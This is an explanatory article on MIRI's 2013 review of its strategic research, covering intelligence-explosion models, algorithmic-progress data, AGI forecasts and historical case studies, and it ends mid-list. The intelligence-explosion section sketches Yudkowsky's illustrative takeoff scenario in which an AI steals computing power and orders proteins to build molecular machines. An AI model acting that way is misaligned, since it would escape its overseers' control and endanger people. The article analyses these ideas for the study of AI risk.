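# MIRI's 2013 review of its strategic and expository research

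## What did the review cover, and how did MIRI rate the work?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of AI systems more intelligent than people. On 8 February 2014 its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, published *2013 in Review: Strategic and Expository Research*, which assessed MIRI's non-technical research from the previous year. This research consisted of papers, book chapters, blog posts and interviews about when very capable AI might arrive, what would follow, and what people could usefully do in advance. The review was the third part of a five-part self-review of the organisation; the other parts covered operations, public outreach, technical research and fundraising. Muehlhauser thought the work had largely met its aims, but that MIRI could have achieved them with less effort, mainly by interviewing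 experts and writing up what it already knew instead of starting large new projects.

### MIRI in 2013

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in July 2000, and it was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 30 January 2013, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. From about 2006 it put most of its effort into outreach, especially the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that it sold in December 2012. The fundraising instalment of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) gives figures that add up to about $1.66 million for the twelve months from March 2013, nearly a third of it from a single gift of cryptocurrency. The institute was still tiny. The review's technical instalment lists five full-time staff at the end of 2013, with four in operations and Yudkowsky as the only researcher. Much of the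 research therefore came from part-time associates, contractors and friends elsewhere, especially at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's group at Oxford.

Muehlhauser sorted MIRI's research into three kinds. Expository research explains what someone has already worked out but not yet written up well. He counted this as research because finding the sources and organizing the argument takes work. His example was "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", an overview of the idea that machines able to design better machines could soon far surpass human intelligence. Strategic research is new work on how the future of AI is likely to unfold and what people can do now to improve it. Muehlhauser included here *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013), a report on how much further an AI would improve by using its intelligence to improve itself.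 Friendly AI research was MIRI's name for technical work, mostly mathematics in 2013, towards a self-improving AI that keeps humane values. An example is "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI", on how an agent that rewrites its own code could be confident that the new version will keep the properties its designers wanted.

The review's categories overlapped. Yudkowsky had labelled his own report the first open problem in Friendly AI, but Muehlhauser classed it as strategy. For most of the review, Muehlhauser also chose not to separate expository pieces from strategic ones, since most were partly both. A year later, in MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), he merged the two categories. The distinction that mattered in practice was between these two kinds of work and the mathematics, which had become the institute's priority in April 2013.

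### What MIRI published

The review lists 51 public items:

- 4 papers that MIRI published itself. Besides Yudkowsky's report, these were a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy of proposed responses to catastrophic risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with abilities as broad as a human's), Katja Grace's data on how fast algorithms improve, and a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen on predicting AGI when one knows very little.
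- 4 papers meant for journals, two of them still awaiting a decision. Their subjects were embryo selection for cognitive ability, races between AI developers, safety engineering for AGI, and the case for Friendly AI.
- 4 chapters in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a peer-reviewed collection from the publisher Springer.
- 9 long analysis posts on the web, such as "When Will AI Be Created?" and "A brief history of ethically concerned scientists".
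- 14 short analysis posts, such as "What is AGI?".
- 16 interviews with experts, on subjects from computer hardware to the risks of new biotechnology.

The total overstates one year's work in some ways and understates it in others. MIRI's people wrote the four book chapters in 2011 and 2012, and one chapter abridged an older essay by Yudkowsky. Several papers had authors who were employed elsewhere, including Bostrom.

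The list left out a good deal of strategic work because it was not public. Muehlhauser estimated that MIRI staff spent more than 100 hours commenting on drafts of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and another 15 or more on a book by the economist Robin Hanson about whole brain emulation. In an October 2013 discussion, published in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), he also spoke of starting a reading group on the Bostrom draft for some of the mathematicians who attended MIRI's workshops. When *Superintelligence* came out later in 2014, Muehlhauser called it the best available summary of the problem MIRI existed to solve. The work on Bostrom's drafts may have achieved more than many of the posts, though an inventory could not show that.

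### Five aims and their grades

Muehlhauser gave five reasons for having supported or done this research. He noted that the reasons were his own, since his colleagues had varying opinions about its purpose.

His first goal was to test MIRI's assumptions and understand people who might disagree. He gave this work a modest grade. Strong tests that are easy to run are hard to find, and the year's work had either weakly confirmed some assumptions or taken small steps towards a proper test. His example of weak confirmation was an interview with the computer scientist Greg Morrisett about secure and reliable systems. Morrisett completely agreed with a MIRI post arguing that mathematical proofs improve security without guaranteeing it. He also thought that rebuilding a system is almost always better than adding security afterwards, which fits MIRI's view that designers must build safety into an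 AI from the start. But Morrisett was there to discuss SAFE, a project that takes this from-scratch approach, so his agreement was largely predictable and should change an observer's mind very little.

The choice of interviewees raises a similar doubt, because including MIRI insiders made the sixteen conversations an easier test. Yampolskiy had just co-written a survey for MIRI, Fallenstein joined its staff in April 2014, and Ben Goertzel had once been its director of research. But Hanson was an opponent who had argued against Yudkowsky in a long debate in 2008, and others had no tie to the institute.

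The second aim was to learn things that could inform action, and here too Muehlhauser reported only small updates. Two interviews he cited give an idea of their size. In *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon*, Muehlhauser (2013) asked a computer architect at Georgia Tech whether computing would keep getting cheaper at its old pace, a premise of many AI forecasts. Esmaeilzadeh explained that engineers could still double the number of transistors on a chip with each generation, but since the mid-2000s the power each transistor uses had stopped falling at a matching rate. A growing share of the chip must therefore stay switched off to prevent overheating. He and his colleagues calculated that adding more processor cores would multiply performance by 3.7 over ten years on realistic assumptions and by 7.9 on very optimistic ones, far below the historical trend. This information is solid, but Esmaeilzadeh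 noted that it applied to general-purpose processors. He thought specialised hardware had a lot of potential and gave graphics chips as one example. AI developers later trained their largest systems on chips of that family.

The other case is *Josef Urban on Machine Learning and Automated Reasoning* (Muehlhauser 2013), an interview with a researcher at Radboud University in the Netherlands. Urban reported that programs could automatically prove 47% of the lemmas in one large library of formal mathematics and 40% of those in another. He predicted that within 20 years, on the same hardware and the same versions of the libraries, programs would prove 80% of the lemmas in each, which can be checked in 2033. Few items in the inventory produced anything as easy to score, but the interview led Muehlhauser to update only slightly on the current state of the field.

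The third aim was to make it easier for other researchers to contribute. He had no good sense of the results and thought they would take several years to show. The only follow-up work he could cite was Grace's study of algorithms, which built on Yudkowsky's report, and MIRI had to commission that itself. He was still optimistic, because early work enables later work in other fields and he expected superintelligence to be no different. This optimism is hard to reconcile with MIRI's (2013) strategy post from the previous April, which said that strategic research on AI risk often fails to gain traction among academics because it is speculative, crosses disciplines and rests on assumptions they may not share.

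Muehlhauser gave a plain yes only to the fourth aim, building relationships with potential contributors. He wrote that many of the interviews had created new ties with helpful experts, but he gave no number and no example of a new contact who had gone on to contribute. Some contacts did lead to others. *Benjamin Pierce on clean-slate security architectures* (Muehlhauser, 2014) followed up the Morrisett conversation with another specialist that May. These friendly contacts did not always agree with MIRI, however. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist and one of the sixteen, recalled on the podcast AXRP (2023) that MIRI's work had long looked to him like a priori philosophy, "almost a form of theology", without a research programme that could make progress. He added that he did not mean this derisively.

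The last aim was to explain small pieces of the reasoning behind MIRI's views. Muehlhauser again had no good measure of success. People in MIRI's community often told him that a post had been clarifying, and two organisations, the charity evaluator GiveWell and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, had linked to his post on combining models when they explained their own methods. Such links are better evidence than compliments because they show what people did, although both groups already had ties to MIRI's community.

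The overall verdict looks generous compared with these grades. One of the five aims got an unqualified pass, two produced small results, and the evidence for the other two was a general expectation and some complimentary remarks. Muehlhauser may have hoped only for small results, which would then count as success, but he did not say beforehand how much would be enough.

### Ten theses for a 2:1 update

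He explained the small results by noting how hard it is to find evidence about the long-term future of AI. He wrote that the field must be ready to accept that "10 PhD theses worth of work" might be needed before "a 2:1 Bayesian update about a strategically relevant variable". The variables he had in mind included AI timelines (when AGI or something stronger will arrive) and takeoff speed (how fast an AI would then pull ahead of people).

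Bayes' rule in its odds form shows how much that buys. Take a hypothesis and some new evidence. The odds after seeing the evidence are the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false:

odds after = likelihood ratio × odds before

A 2:1 update comes from evidence that is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, and it doubles the odds. Someone who starts at 1:1 (50%) ends at 2:1, or about 67%. Someone who starts at 1:9 (10%) ends at 2:9, which is 2 chances in 11, or about 18%.

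So ten doctorates might turn an even chance into a moderate lean, or make an unlikely claim somewhat less unlikely. Moving a sceptic from 10% to 90% means changing the odds from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81, which takes between six and seven doublings. At Muehlhauser's rate of ten theses per doubling, that would require more than sixty theses, even if each batch of evidence were independent of the last and all of it pointed the same way.

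He gave the figure as his own reaction to the difficulty, without deriving it, and it reads better as a warning about effort than as an estimate. Taken at face value, though, it means that a year of posts and interviews, most of which took hours or days, could hardly have shifted the large questions. Whether a small shift matters depends on the decision. Moving from 10% to 18% matters a great deal to a funder whose threshold for acting is 15%, but changes nothing for one whose threshold is 5% or 50%.

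Muehlhauser responded by wanting more researchers. He also mentioned a second benefit, that learning many facts from relevant fields probably improves one's intuitions about them, even when no single fact changes a forecast. That may well be true, but no outsider could check it, and he did not publish before-and-after probabilities for any of the variables, which might have let one try.

### What the grades rested on

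Muehlhauser called the grades subjective impressions, based on his own reasoning and a few conversations with people who followed MIRI's research closely. Those people were sympathetic, and they had read MIRI's nearly complete draft of the inventory and aims before they gave their opinions.

The only figures he gave on reach were page views, in a footnote. "When Will AI Be Created?" had the most, with about 15,500 unique views. The Aaronson and Esmaeilzadeh interviews had about 13,500 each, and Yudkowsky's piece on robots and unemployment had about 12,000. The rest had 5,000 or fewer, including *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with about 3,500. By comparison, the whole site had about 28,600 unique visitors a month, according to the outreach instalment of MIRI's *2013 in Review*.

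These numbers are a weak measure of influence. Muehlhauser pointed out that older pages had had longer to collect visits. The software also did not count PDF downloads, which matters most for the papers, since a researcher who downloaded Yudkowsky's report directly was not counted. Aaronson's post *Luke Muehlhauser interviews me about philosophical progress* sent readers of his popular blog to the interview, so the interview's 13,500 views partly reflect the size of his following.

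The underlying problem was the review's method. The director was grading a programme that he had run and partly written himself. He had no survey of the researchers he hoped to reach and nothing to compare the work with, such as similar research elsewhere or what the same hours might have produced in another use. The April strategy post had defined the three kinds of research but not the five aims, so MIRI published its goals and its grades together. By contrast, in its self-evaluation that same month, GiveWell (2014) quoted the plans it had published a year earlier and compared its progress against them. It closed the series with a metrics report, in which it counted $17.36 million that donors had given to its top charities in 2013. The comparison is a little unfair, because a charity evaluator can count money and an institute that hopes to change how people think about superintelligence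 has no such unit, but MIRI could easily have written down its aims in advance.

Muehlhauser knew that the measurement was weak. In the operations instalment of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2013), he blamed a lack of executive time and his own failure to set deadlines. In the review of strategic research, he proposed surveying the people MIRI wanted to influence as a plausible first step. MIRI was capable of running such a survey, as it had recently asked nearly everyone who gave more than $3,000 in 2013 why they gave, and about 35 of them answered. When he reviewed 2014, however, he judged that the five-part format "took more effort to produce than it was worth". MIRI instead published a much shorter section on strategic research, which counted analyses, papers and interviews, compared the output with the year's plans, and again included no survey of the researchers.

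## What did MIRI's research say about an intelligence explosion?

The most ambitious item in the inventory was Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which MIRI released in April 2013. Yudkowsky described the 40,000-word paper as initial steps, and as a more coherent successor to his 2008 debate with Hanson. It builds on the idea of an intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. Yudkowsky wanted to know how strong the effect would be. If an AI uses its ability to improve itself, through more computing power, faster hardware or better algorithms, how much more ability does it gain, and can it keep reinvesting those gains? He called this the problem of returns on cognitive reinvestment.

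### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky explained the stakes using k, a number from nuclear physics. It is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. A chain reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago set off the first man-made critical fission reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. The pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes.

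The speed of the return matters too. About 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products, and without them k would have been 0.9946. These delayed neutrons kept the reaction slow enough to control. Yudkowsky noted that if k had been 1.0006 for the immediate ("prompt") neutrons alone, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could pull out his control rod in careful steps because he understood uranium, but nobody has a similar understanding of how an AI's ability responds to more hardware or better code.

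Yudkowsky then sketched three positions on where k lies for an AI improving itself.

If k is below 1, self-improvement fizzles. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so an AI that puts in work w might gain only log(w). Adding that gain to the next round's work barely helps. With w at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the successive gains are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915. People might build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that a million copies achieve little more than one, because the easy discoveries have already been made.

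If k is just above 1, growth is steady, which Yudkowsky called combustion. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades by reinvesting what clever people produce, and on this view replacing brains with chips does not change the pattern. One AI would also be small beside an economy of seven billion people, so progress would come from the whole world's research. Yudkowsky attributed this view roughly to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. Steady growth could still be fast, since Hanson expected the world economy to double every month to a year, compared with about every fifteen years at the time.

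An intelligence explosion happens when k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly. An AI rewrites its own software, or rents or steals computing power, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. In Yudkowsky's illustration, it then learns to predict how proteins fold, orders custom proteins from laboratories by email, and uses them to build molecular machines and much faster computers.

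### The argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky believed in an intelligence explosion, and his main evidence was human evolution. By his figures, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* about 1.8 million. If each improvement in intelligence had been ten times as hard to evolve as the one before, the later step should have taken far longer than the earlier one.

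He anticipated the objection that these are three arbitrary points in the fossil record and that nobody knows how much cleverer each species was than the last, so he added an argument about energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Natural selection should divide energy among the organs so that an extra unit adds about as much to reproductive success in one as in another. A mutation might let the brain do the same work on 19%. If further thinking were worth little, or further neurons added little thinking, selection would then shift the saved energy to other organs and brains would shrink. Hominid brains instead grew to around four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Better algorithms must therefore have raised the value of having more brain, much as cheaper electricity can lead people to spend more on lighting.

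Yudkowsky extended this reasoning from evolution to AI. Natural selection did not get better at improving brains as brains improved, but a self-improving AI would use the ability it was improving to make further improvements. He argued that if natural selection made steady gains without this feedback, an AI with it should improve faster and faster.

The energy argument is the strongest part of this, but its range is limited. It counts against sharply diminishing returns between ape and human, though Yudkowsky accepted that it gives very little quantitative information, and it cannot show what happens above human level. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people, which suggests that selection for brain size had eased off by then. Yudkowsky answered that nobody has a specific reason to expect the difficulty to jump just above human level. That is fair, but it rests on simplicity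 rather than measurement.

Another worry is that selection for intelligence may have intensified, hiding a fall in the returns. Yudkowsky answered this with population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a population of N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. For an advantage of 3% in a population of 500,000, that means a 6% chance and about 875 generations. If the benefit of each new mutation had shrunk towards zero, evolution would have stalled. But this argument sets a minimum only for gains in fitness, and gains in intelligence can be smaller. Yudkowsky conceded that where mates prefer whoever seems even slightly cleverer, a small gain in intelligence brings a disproportionately large reproductive advantage.

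The largest gap is in the reinvestment step. If intelligence rises in direct proportion to the total effort spent on improving it, and an AI supplies effort in proportion to its intelligence, then growth is exponential with a constant doubling time, as in the combustion case. For the doubling time to keep shrinking, returns must be steeper than proportional. Yudkowsky read the hominid record as linear or moderately steeper, and granted that rising selection pressure could account for the extra steepness, so his best evidence is near the border between his two cases. Exponential growth could still be very fast if the AI reinvested within hours, but fossils can't show how quickly an AI would reinvest.

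He used the same reasoning to make a prediction he called "bottleneck or breakthrough". A self-improving AI with no outside help should either stall, as every AI of 2013 did, or break through into a fast explosion. Some systems might fall between the two and improve themselves slowly and steadily, but he expected that zone to be narrow and any AI in it to be moving towards the explosion.

### Hanson's objection and the unbuilt models

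Hanson objected to the method as much as to the conclusion. In 2008 he had argued that new abstractions are easy to invent but hard to evaluate, so people should test them on familiar matters before applying them to remote ones. He preferred to extend patterns that historians and economists can measure. Growth had jumped to a faster rate a few times before, with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and AI might bring another such jump. There was no comparable record for quantities like "returns on better brain design."

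Yudkowsky replied that a trend holds only while whatever produces it stays the same. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who made the point about inflation and unemployment in the 1970s. In the popular form of Moore's law, human engineers double computing speed every 18 months. If the engineers ran on computers, the next doubling would take 18 months, the one after that 9, then 4.5, and speed would become infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky did not believe the figure, but he thought the direction was right. He also complained that everyone who extends past patterns picks a different one. Ray Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose the coming of agriculture, and an online commenter chose failed prophecies of a new world.

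Both had a point, since the pace of research surely depends on who is doing it, and the 36-month sum can badly mislead because it assumes, without measurement, that every doubling needs as much research as the last. Hanson's later objection, which Muehlhauser reproduced on his website, was more specific. Hanson compared the idea of one AI racing ahead of everyone from inside a single laboratory to "a super-villain comic book plot", and wrote that in 60 years of AI research, high-level design had made only a modest difference to how well systems performed.

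Yudkowsky's proposal for settling such disputes had three steps:

1. Turn each person's view into explicit growth curves, and state which past observations are supposed to rule out which curves.
2. Put the rival views into one common model, so that readers can see which assumptions lead to which outcomes.
3. Build a model broad enough to contain something like the truth, give simpler curves more weight at the start, update on history by Bayes' rule, and check how far the answers move when the assumptions change.

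He thought even the finished model would answer only a handful of yes-or-no questions. He estimated that the whole project would be at least the size of a doctoral thesis, and he carried out none of the steps himself. One reader thought a competent writer could turn the report into a journal submission in about a week by cutting and rearranging it. Others complained that a single k was too crude, since returns might differ greatly between weak and superhuman systems, and that none of the section titles mentioned returns on AI research itself, the most relevant kind. The last complaint was a good one, because an AI only as capable as the world's AI researchers combined would at first make progress at the speed they already do.

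### Grace's data on algorithms

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), a follow-up study that MIRI commissioned, offered a partial answer. Grace reasoned that if intelligence becomes software, the past improvement of software is a natural place to look for evidence. She gathered results from solver competitions, chess rating lists, Go servers, factoring records, physics simulations, commercial optimisation software and standard tests of speech and image recognition.

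Some of the figures were these:

- Chess programs gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades. Elo is a rating scale on which a 50-point lead means an expected score of about 57%. Hardware seemed to account for roughly half the gain.
- Go programs gained about one stone a year over three decades, a stone being the unit of handicap between players. Hardware again seemed to explain about half.
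- Programs for Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, improved by 5–15% a year in recent competitions. Grace had 190,074 results from the contests of 2007, 2009 and 2011.
- Some methods for mixed integer programming, a kind of optimisation used in planning, roughly doubled in speed every year.

Across the six areas, gains from better algorithms were about 50–100% as large as gains from better hardware, and progress was mostly smooth from year to year. These findings partly supported each side. Software had improved a great deal, and an AI that rewrote its own code without waiting for new chips would depend on such gains. Yudkowsky had cited the chess program Deep Rybka 3, which was rated about 500 Elo points above IBM's Deep Blue while using roughly a fifth of the computing power. But smooth progress fits Hanson's picture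 better than the idea that a sudden insight could put one project far ahead.

Grace warned that her sample probably overstated software progress, because people write about algorithms that have improved quickly, and things that are easy to measure tend to improve faster than things that are not. Hanson (2013), in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, quoted an example from a draft of her report in which one calculation became 43 million times faster, about 1,000 times from better processors and 43,000 times from better algorithms. Such cases are memorable because they are extreme, so Grace trusted competitions, whose organisers choose the problems in advance, more than histories written afterwards. In the SAT data, surveys of problems chosen after the fact showed much faster progress than the contests did.

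The more serious gap for Yudkowsky's purposes was that Grace had plenty of data on results but little on how much research had gone into them, and a return is the ratio of results to research. No one at MIRI soon filled this gap. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeated her main estimate with "low confidence" and no newer data, and noted that machine learning had sped up since.

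### From k to r

Researchers have since built something close to the model that Yudkowsky asked for. A clear version is Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which covers the case where AI systems do all the research on AI software while the amount of hardware stays fixed. Nothing in this case has to wait for new factories, which is close to what Yudkowsky meant by a prompt reaction.

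The central quantity is r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of the total research ever done on it. "Doubling" here means that the same hardware does twice as much useful thinking. Two forces compete. Ideas get harder to find, so each software doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But each doubling also doubles the AI workforce. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives the time each doubling takes compared with the last:

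2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, each takes 1.19 times as long, and progress slows. Starting from a first doubling of one month, the difference looks like this:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a 64-fold gain | Time to a 4,096-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 4.6 months | 6.9 months |
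| 1.0 | the same | 6 months | 12 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 9.7 months | 37 months |

In theory, the top row reaches infinity after about nine months. But r must fall as software nears physical limits, and nobody knows how far off those are. The bottom row matters as much, because it is technically a fizzle but still brings a 64-fold gain within a year. Yudkowsky's three labels don't show that what a government or a company would have time to do depends on the length of the first doubling as well as on whether the return is above or below 1.

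Published estimates do not settle whether r is above or below 1. Forethought reports central figures from the research group Epoch of 1.4 for computer vision, 0.8 for chess, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), 3.5 for SAT solvers and 1.1 for linear programming. Chess and SAT, two of the fields Grace had studied, fall on opposite sides of 1. The vision estimate has a range of 0.8 to 2.4 and uses the number of researchers as a stand-in for research effort. Forethought put r for AI software at about 1 to 4 after allowing for new capabilities and for improvements made after a model's main training, then cut this to 0.5 to 2 for the case of fixed hardware.

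The dispute is over that cut. All the historical data come from decades in which computing power was growing, and some of the progress credited to researchers may be due to the computers on which they tested their ideas. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* provides evidence for this. Most of the innovations it tested gave small gains, which together improved efficiency less than tenfold. Most of the past decade's gains in training efficiency came from innovations that help more as training runs get larger. If the runs stop growing, much of this progress may stop too.

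Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, which suggests that small experiments can stand in for large ones. But if a useful experiment must be nearly as big as the newest model, and the newest model keeps growing to use up every gain in efficiency, the number of experiments stays the same however many AI researchers there are. Labour and computing are then what economists call complements, and adding one without the other achieves little. If careful reasoning and small trials can replace big ones, the two are substitutes and the feedback loop can continue. Training time is a lesser obstacle. New models can take months to train, but developers could use part of each efficiency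 gain to shorten training runs, so Forethought expects training time to delay an explosion more than prevent it.

### The predictions beside the record

Yudkowsky's 2013 account has held up well in one respect. He said an explosion might start if someone with money applied an unprecedented amount of computing power to algorithms that scale. AI companies built their strongest systems by investing heavily in scalable algorithms, although this has not so far set off the rapid cascade he described.

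The protein example has held up less well. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI solved protein structure prediction on its way past human intelligence. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a specialised program designed by human researchers, largely solved the problem for single proteins, and no intelligence explosion came before or after. A narrow tool could therefore do something he had associated with a runaway general intelligence. This does not refute the scenario, because he offered proteins only as an example and the AI in it also had to design new molecules and build with them.

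The "bottleneck or breakthrough" prediction is harder to score. It was about an AI improving itself without outside help, so neither half fits AI systems that help build their successors with people still in charge. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic estimated, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

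The rise may mean that AI is crossing the narrow zone Yudkowsky described. The figure doubled more than four times in six months, from under 1% to 26%, and fewer than two more doublings would bring it to 100%. The r model starts to apply at full automation, so if AI is crossing that zone, the value of r could soon matter in practice.

On a sceptical reading, the share of the work that Claude does is a poor guide to speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the whole would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The remaining tasks may also be the hardest to hand over, in which case the share will not keep doubling. Ege Erdil, a researcher who co-wrote a 2022 study of progress in computer vision, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about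 a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

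## What did the forecasts and historical case studies find?

Planners can make only limited use of knowing how fast an intelligence explosion would run if they have no idea when one might start. MIRI published two pieces on the date in 2013. It also asked Jonah Sinick, a researcher who had done similar work with GiveWell, to study historical cases for evidence on whether people can usefully prepare for an event decades away and whether policy-makers will handle AGI well. The forecasting pieces supported great uncertainty about the date. The historical work gave some small reasons for worry, but MIRI drew no confident conclusion from it.

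### When will it arrive?

Muehlhauser's post for MIRI, *When Will AI Be Created?*, appeared in May 2013, in a week when several magazines were discussing the subject. Kevin Drum of *Mother Jones* expected machines as smart as people by 2040, and writers at *Forbes* and *The Economist* roughly agreed. Muehlhauser reviewed the usual methods of predicting such a date and found them all weak. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a 2014 discussion guide to Bostrom's book, sets out his reasons. Surveys of experts probably reached too many optimists, and research on forecasting suggested that experts are bad at this kind of prediction. Hardware followed fairly regular trends, but software looked like the bottleneck, and its progress was less smooth and harder to measure. An end to Moore's law, a social collapse or a change in research incentives could also shift the date substantially.

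He concluded that nobody should be confident that human-level AI was less than 30 years away, or that it was more than 100 years away. He suggested that forecasters could do better by giving numbers, pooling their predictions, breaking the problem into simpler parts and naming in advance the "signposts" that would show how events were unfolding.

Figures in the reading guide support his doubts about surveys. MIRI had arranged for public predictions to be collected, and their median was about 2040, close to the survey results. But the dates from people working specifically on AGI looked like the most optimistic half of the dates from AI researchers in general. Choosing whom to ask might therefore move the median by a few decades, although the specialists may also have known more. The wording of the question mattered even more. When Hanson asked researchers what share of the distance to human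 level their own subfield had covered in the past 20 years, their typical answers implied a wait of about 200 years.

Yudkowsky was blunter about the timing of an intelligence explosion: "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!" He pointed to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who calculated in 1988 how much computing power would match a human brain. Supercomputers reached that level in 2008, several years ahead of Moravec's schedule, and no human-level AI appeared. Yudkowsky accepted that even "I don't know" has to correspond to some spread of probabilities over the decades. His median date was 45 years earlier than that of Carl Shulman, a researcher in MIRI's circle, and the two were still trying to work out why. A draft of the report had put the medians at about 2035 and 2080. The two had discussed the subject at length and knew much the same evidence, so the gap must have come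 largely from how they weighed it.

In *Predicting AGI*, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) tried to forecast when researchers would have a clear idea of how much work remained before AGI. They compared this to predicting when a plane will start taxiing to the runway rather than when it will take off.

Their model starts from ignorance. Suppose the breakthrough that starts the taxiing has the same chance of happening every year, but nobody knows what that chance is. Each year without a breakthrough makes the high values less believable, so the longer people have waited, the longer they should expect to go on waiting. Averaging over the possible values gives what statisticians call a Pareto distribution:

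chance of still waiting after t more years = (T ÷ (T + t))^α

Here T is the time people have already waited, and α sets how quickly the chance falls. For example, if T is the 57 years from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI research got its name, to 2013, and α is 1, the median wait is another 57 years (these values are not Fallenstein and Mennen's). The chance of a breakthrough is then 15% in the next ten years, but only about 4% in the ten years around the median. A bell curve with the same median and a standard deviation of 20 years would put less than 1% on the next decade and about 20% on the decade around the median.

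The Pareto curve therefore puts more weight on both the near and the very distant future, since the same numbers imply a 10% chance of waiting more than five centuries. Fallenstein and Mennen concluded, in a passage that MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) quotes, that planners should put "a much greater emphasis on short-term strategies" than a bell curve would suggest. This advice makes sense even for someone who thinks a long wait is more likely than not, because only short-term plans will be ready if the wait is short.

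The model's weakness is that it uses almost no information about AI. Its answer depends on the chosen start date and on α, and Fallenstein and Mennen stressed how weak the evidence was. Open Philanthropy later used similar reasoning for AGI itself, treating years, researchers' time and computing power as "trials" that had so far failed. It estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, but other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

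### Can people plan decades ahead?

Sinick's first project began with a question from Aaronson, who asked how anyone could act on the risk of unfriendly AI while knowing so little about AI. In the emails that Muehlhauser and Sinick (2013) published as *Can we know what to do about AI?*, Muehlhauser reported that Aaronson had this doubt because he believed AI was several centuries away. Aaronson said that a significant chance of AI within a few decades would almost certainly change his view of which tasks were most pressing.

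Muehlhauser still pursued a harder version of the objection, that even if AI may well arrive this century, a narrowly targeted action taken now might miss its target, backfire or have no lasting effect. If past actions of this kind usually failed, that would count against MIRI's mathematical research and in favour of broader measures, such as improving the institutions that will have to deal with future crises. MIRI had promised to publish the whole exchange with only minor editing, so readers can see Sinick change his mind.

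Sinick changed his mind about *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book on population and resources that many people remember as a failed prophecy of doom. On 22 June 2013 he declared the matter settled, though he had not yet read the book. The authors whose ages he could find were 31 or younger, two of the four had not finished their doctorates, and they seemed to have missed the obvious point that people replace scarce resources with others. He also counted the book's failure as evidence against MIRI's forecasting, since MIRI's staff were young too. Muehlhauser asked whether the analysis had actually been wrong, and two weeks later, having read most of the book, Sinick reversed his verdict. The authors discussed substitution at length, and their main claim was that society would probably collapse by 2100 if the use of resources kept growing exponentially. Sinick was impressed by how carefully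 they reasoned, and thought that both critics and admirers had misrepresented them.

This was good for the book's reputation, but MIRI learned little about planning from it. The book's warning about 2100 was conditional and could not yet have turned out wrong, and its authors made no policy recommendations whose results Sinick could trace.

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius was a better test. In 1896 he modelled how the Earth's temperature depends on carbon dioxide, and according to Sinick, scientists still use his equation. However, Arrhenius badly underestimated how quickly people would burn fossil fuels, and he expected warming to benefit humanity. If people had burned more fuel because they believed him, they would probably have done harm. Someone could similarly foresee a technical problem with AI correctly but misjudge how soon it will matter or which policies will help.

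The mathematician Norbert Wiener did worst. He believed automation would make low-skilled workers unemployable and cause a crisis far worse than the Great Depression, and he lobbied union leaders to resist automation. Sinick thought Wiener had overlooked how markets adjust, had changed his mind very little as evidence came in, and had relied on a single line of argument. In its summary that September, MIRI added that the mass unemployment might still happen eventually. Sinick based his judgement mostly on a paper about Wiener's views. He also read Wiener's 1960 article on machines that pursue the wrong goal too fast for people to stop them, a subject much closer to MIRI's concerns, but found its predictions too vague to grade.

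Sinick and Muehlhauser set most of the other candidates aside:

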